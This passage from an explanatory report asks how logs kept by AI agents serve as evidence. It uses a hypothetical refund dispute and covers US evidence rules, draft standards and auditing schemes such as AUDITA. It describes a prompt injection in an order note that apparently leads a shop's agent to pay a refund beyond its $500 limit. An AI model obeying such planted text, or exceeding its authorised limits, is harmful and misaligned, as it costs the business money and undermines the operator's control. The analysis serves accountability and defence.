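Two draft standards are meant to supply the missing detail. ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard on AI logging, and prEN 18229-1 is a European one written to support the Act. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported in June that neither was final, and neither had been published by late September. According to VDE, a German technical association, the European draft covers how to choose which events to log, how to support monitoring and what to tell deployers. That list doesn't mention tampering or authorship, but it gives only broad topics, so the draft may still cover them. The summary in CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* lists security and privacy among the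 international draft's subjects, but that doesn't show that the draft requires tamper-evident logs.

### Three accounts of one refund

Suppose the shop sues to recover the $4,800. The customer argues that the shop had raised its limit to $5,000, so the agent was allowed to pay him. The shop blames a prompt injection in the order note. It also wants to hold the model's provider responsible, but the provider denies that the model was at fault. The shop, the customer, the provider and the payment service all have records.

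| Party | Records it may hold | Motive to alter them | What its records alone can establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Screenshots of the chat, a bank statement | Add a promise by the shop, or remove a message in which he planted the new limit | The bank statement shows that the money arrived. The screenshots can't show system messages, which he never saw |
| Shop | Harness log, settings history, order notes | Delete a change to the limit, or add an injection to the order note | What its files contain now, or what they contained earlier if an outsider holds a dated fingerprint |
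| Model's provider | Copies of the model calls, internal fault reports | Hide a malfunction | What text the model received and returned, if the copies are honest |
| Payment service | Transaction record, any signed approval it checked | Little, unless it made a mistake itself | When it paid, how much and to whom |

An investigator could start with the provider's copy of the model call that requested the refund, because neither the customer nor the shop can rewrite that copy. Where the new limit appears in it matters a great deal.

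| Where the new limit appears | Whose account it favours | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| In a system message, with a matching change in the shop's settings history | The customer's | Whether the manager made the change or someone used his password |
| In a system message and in the order note, with no change in the settings | The shop's, in part, because its own harness gave the note the operator's authority | Who wrote the note |
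| Only in the order note, labelled as tool output | The shop's | Who wrote the note, and whether the model should have ignored it |
| Nowhere | The shop's claim against the provider, because the model seems to have exceeded its limit unprompted | Whether the provider's copy is complete |

If the limit appears in the shop's log but not in the provider's copy, at least one of those records is wrong. A third copy, such as one from a proxy the shop doesn't control, could help identify which.

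The second and third cases depend on who wrote the order note. The shop's order system may show that the text came from the customer's account, which would badly damage his case. But the shop also controls that system and has a reason to change the record so that the text appears to come from his account.

No log can settle whether the model was at fault. Replaying the conversation could show how often the model follows the note, but somebody still has to decide what rate is acceptable, which depends on what the provider promised and how the shop used the model. In the second case, the provider could point to its own guidance if, like Anthropic, it warns developers against copying outside text into system messages.

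If the provider kept no copy, the court would have only the shop's log, the customer's screenshots and a payment record that both sides accept. The shop might also have deleted its files, as the operator in the Matplotlib dispute reportedly did.

### Authenticating a log in a US court

US federal courts treat the authenticity of a record separately from the truth of its contents. Under Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a party has to present enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that an item is what the party says it is. Furman (2026), the federal judge who chairs the committee that drafts changes to these rules, calls this a low standard in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*.

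The evidence a party needs depends on what it claims the item is. If the customer offers the refund log as the shop's log, an employee's testimony that the harness saved this file may be enough. If he offers line 3 as the manager's order, he needs some evidence that the manager wrote it, and the "system" label is weak evidence of that.

Rule 902 lets a party authenticate some records without calling a witness. Under Rule 902(13), a qualified person certifies in writing that an electronic system produced the record and that the system produces accurate results. Rule 902(14) covers copies of electronic data. A qualified person usually certifies a copy by checking that its hash matches the original's. A technician could honestly certify a copy of the refund log after the manager had changed $500 to $5,000, because the altered file and its copy would have the same hash.

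The other side can still dispute the contents. The official note to Rule 902(13), quoted in Furman's report, says that a certification "does not preclude an objection that the information produced is unreliable". The Hearsay study would support such an objection, because it found missing or mislabelled entries even in logs that nobody had altered.

Courts sometimes mix the question of whether evidence is authentic with the question of whether it is reliable. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, a Texas Law Review essay, examines 19 federal opinions from January 2020 to April 2026 that discuss this part of Rule 901, which lets a party authenticate evidence by showing that a process "produces an accurate result". That wording brings reliability into a test of authenticity. A court in Mississippi, for example, held that movement data from a UPS truck wasn't self-authenticating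 because the certificates didn't address the system's accuracy. A New York court held that a certificate wasn't enough to admit spreadsheets of encrypted messages because it established neither their origin nor their reliability. A party that wants to use an agent's log should therefore be ready to explain how the harness writes it, even if the dispute seems to be only about whose file it is.

A party that calls a record fake also needs more than suspicion. Blakes' *When The Evidence Is The Suspect* (2026) describes *R. v. Flett*, a Canadian case in which the accused argued that Snapchat videos of them with a handgun might be deepfakes. The court held that they had only raised the "spectre of AI", and it relied on testimony that the people in the videos looked as the accused did when arrested. A court might respond the same way if the furniture shop merely argued that anyone could have edited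 the log.

But convincing signs of forgery can end a case. In *Mendones v. Cushman and Wakefield*, a California court noticed robotic speech in the plaintiffs' videos and odd typefaces in screenshots of supposed iPhone messages. It concluded that someone had altered some of the evidence with AI and dismissed the case permanently. The court also doubted other exhibits but lacked the time, money and expertise to investigate them all. A forged agent log may be harder to spot by eye because it is plain text, with no face or typeface to examine.

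### Proposed rules on AI evidence

Furman's committee has been working on a new Rule 707 for AI output that a party presents without an expert. Under the revised version, the party would have to show that the output rests on sufficient data and reliable methods, and would ordinarily need an expert after all. The committee declined to advance the rule in May 2026 and arranged for technical and legal experts to examine it in the autumn.

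Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) reports that panelists at the October 15 meeting struggled to separate AI-generated conclusions from the ordinary use of software. Law360's undated *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. The Texas Law Review essay estimates that even if officials revive the project, the rule couldn't take effect before December 2029.

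Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* summarises the objections. Trial lawyers feared that an earlier draft would cover routine evidence such as location data, and others feared that expert costs would favour wealthy parties. The Department of Justice thought existing rules were sufficient. One witness testified that a January 2026 search found no cases in which a party had tried to offer a generative model's conclusions without an expert (U.S. Courts, 2026).

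Rule 707 would probably have little effect on the refund log itself. It covers output that would count as expert testimony if a person gave it, and a tool call for $4,800 is a record of a request, which a person could report without being an expert. The rule would matter more if the shop had a model read the log and conclude that an injection caused the payment. GPT-5.6 Sol did this kind of analysis on the Hugging Face transcripts and missed altered tool calls on its first search.

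The committee is also holding in reserve a draft Rule 901(c) on deepfakes. A party that alleges fabrication by generative AI would first have to present evidence of it, and the other side would then have to show that the item is more likely than not authentic. Baker Botts reports that the committee seems divided, perhaps because only 15 of 931 judges surveyed had faced a deepfake challenge. As drafted, the rule wouldn't apply if the shop's manager typed $5,000 into the log himself, because he wouldn't have used generative AI.

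### Why one entry can disprove a claim but a whole log can't prove it

The shop may want to make a broader claim, for instance that its agent paid no large refund in March without a manager's approval. Zhao would call this claim auditable if the shop fixed certain things before anyone looked at the records:

- the policy and its version
- the actions and period the claim covers
- the records needed to check it, and who writes each one
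- the rule for reaching a verdict.

The verdict can be that the records contradict the claim, that they support it, or that the question is undecidable.

Let $A$ be the set of large refunds that the agent really paid in March, $L$ the set of those in its log, and $G$ the set of refunds with a recorded approval. The claim is that $A \subseteq G$, meaning that every refund had an approval. Zhao assumes that the agent and the team running it may leave actions out of the log but never invent any, so $L \subseteq A$. It follows that

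$$L \not\subseteq G \;\Rightarrow\; A \not\subseteq G, \qquad \text{but} \qquad L \subseteq G \;\not\Rightarrow\; A \subseteq G$$

A single logged refund without an approval disproves the claim that the agent paid only approved refunds. Even if every logged refund has an approval, the claim could still be false, because the agent may have paid others that aren't in the log.

Zhao proves the second point with two possible histories. In one, the agent pays two approved refunds and logs both. In the other, it also pays a third refund without approval and doesn't log it. The two logs are identical, so an auditor who reads only the log must reach the same verdict in both cases, and "supported" would be wrong in one of them. Signing the entries or giving an outsider their latest fingerprint wouldn't change this.

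Even to disprove the claim, the auditor needs more than a signed entry and must also know that the list of approvals is complete, because a missing approval may just be a lost record. Zhao gives the example of an invented firm whose policy requires a person to approve each external email with an attachment, with the approval recorded on a separate server. The agent sends one such email after a user clicks "confirm" in the agent's own chat window, and the server has no approval for it. If the server's records are complete, that email contradicts the firm's claim. The server has lost its records for the hour when another email was sent, so the verdict on that email is undecidable.

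To support its claim about March, the shop would have to match every large refund in the payment service's records to an approval. It would also have to show that the agent had no other way to send money. Doing both would take much more work than finding one exception.

The assumption that nobody invents entries is reasonable for a company that wants to look compliant, since it has no reason to record false violations. The assumption fails when someone wants to blame the agent. The employee who pays a friend $4,800 by hand and logs it as the agent's tool call puts an item in $L$ that isn't in $A$. The modified aider in the Hearsay study also invented text. A signed log entry for such a payment shows a violation by the agent only if an independent record shows that the agent made the payment. The payment service's records may not be enough, because the employee and the agent could use the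 same account.

Zhao hasn't tested the method on a real agent, and the proofs apply only when their assumptions hold. Even a complete set of records wouldn't show what the manager understood when he approved a refund.

### AUDITA and false blame

*Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) addresses the risk that an employee like this one could shift blame onto someone else. It describes an audit system for groups of AI agents, robots and human supervisors. Participants sign their messages and cite the earlier messages they acted on, and a recorder adds each message to an append-only record. Several parties, such as the vendor, the operator and the insurer, hold the record's latest fingerprint.

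After an accident or a bad payment, AUDITA discards any message whose intended effect never came about. It then looks for the smallest set of remaining messages $X$ without which the outcome wouldn't have happened, if necessary while holding another set $W$ fixed as it was. Everyone with a message in $X$ gets a grade for involvement:

$$\rho = \frac{1}{|X| + |W|}$$

If removing the manager's order alone would have prevented the refund, his grade is 1. If two managers had each sent an order that was enough on its own to release the money, an investigator would have to remove both orders to prevent the refund, so each manager's grade would be 1/2. AUDITA reruns the incident without the messages in $X$ before it reports them as a cause.

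An insider can still make an innocent person look involved. Suppose the shop's manager secretly sets the agent to overpay whenever a certain customer asks for a refund, and to cite the customer's request each time. Without the request there would have been no overpayment, so the customer's grade is 1. Du and Chen accept this, but AUDITA finds someone culpable only if they also broke a duty registered in advance, and asking for a refund doesn't break one. They prove that, under their assumptions, AUDITA never finds a rule-abiding participant culpable. Deleting messages can make its verdict less certain but can't raise the minimum grade of someone whose own messages all pass the checks.

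The proofs depend on three assumptions that the refund case could easily violate.

| Assumption | How it could fail at the shop |
|---|---|
| Investigators can rerun the system exactly | The shop uses a closed model, so reruns give only statistical evidence |
| Participants influence each other only through recorded messages | The manager gives an employee an instruction by phone |
| Nobody steals a signing key | A thief signs an order as the manager |

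The last failure is the most serious here, because AUDITA would attribute the thief's order to the manager. The result also depends on who writes the list of duties, because if the shop writes it alone, it could give itself very few.

Existing methods are poor at identifying which agent caused a multi-agent task to fail, and at which step. Du and Chen cite a benchmark on which the best methods identified the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step 14.2% of the time. They report that AUDITA's error was about a third of a standard method's on groups of agents solving maths problems. AUDITA also assigned responsibility exactly right on CulpaBench, a set of incidents modelled on real robot accidents. But Du and Chen built CulpaBench themselves and planted the correct answers, so the perfect score mainly shows that the system works as designed.

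### The case against keeping more records

Deciding who caused the refund may require the full conversation, the order note, the settings history and the payment record. The shop can't tell in advance which conversations will be disputed, so it would have to keep all these records for every customer, even though few will be in a dispute. Each extra copy could leak, and the shop has to erase a customer's data from every copy on request.

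More detailed logs also reveal more about staff. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls aren't enough for high-risk work that people and AI systems share, because many failures come from breakdowns in delegation and oversight. The refund case fits this description. But a log that shows how carefully the manager reviewed each request also shows his employer how fast he works and how often he makes mistakes. If the shop used the log to judge his performance, he might start discussing difficult cases by phone, where the log wouldn't capture them.

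Storage is probably the smallest cost, since most shops could afford a few extra copies of text. Someone also has to maintain the recorder, keep its keys safe and handle requests for the records, which is harder for a small shop than for a large company.

Zhao replies that a second record should hold only the fields needed to check a claim, with limits on who can read it and for how long. To check that a manager approved every large refund, an auditor needs the order number, the amount, the time and a reference to the approval. The record could use a staff number instead of a name. The record could also protect staff, since a complete list of approvals is good evidence that a manager did not approve a refund.

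This works for claims about approvals but not for the dispute over the injection, which depends on the exact text the model received. The shop could encrypt that text, give the key to someone outside the company and open only the conversation in dispute, using the redaction methods in the draft standards. It could also keep full text only when a customer asks for a refund of more than $200. An attacker who knew the threshold could stay below it but would gain much less from each refund.
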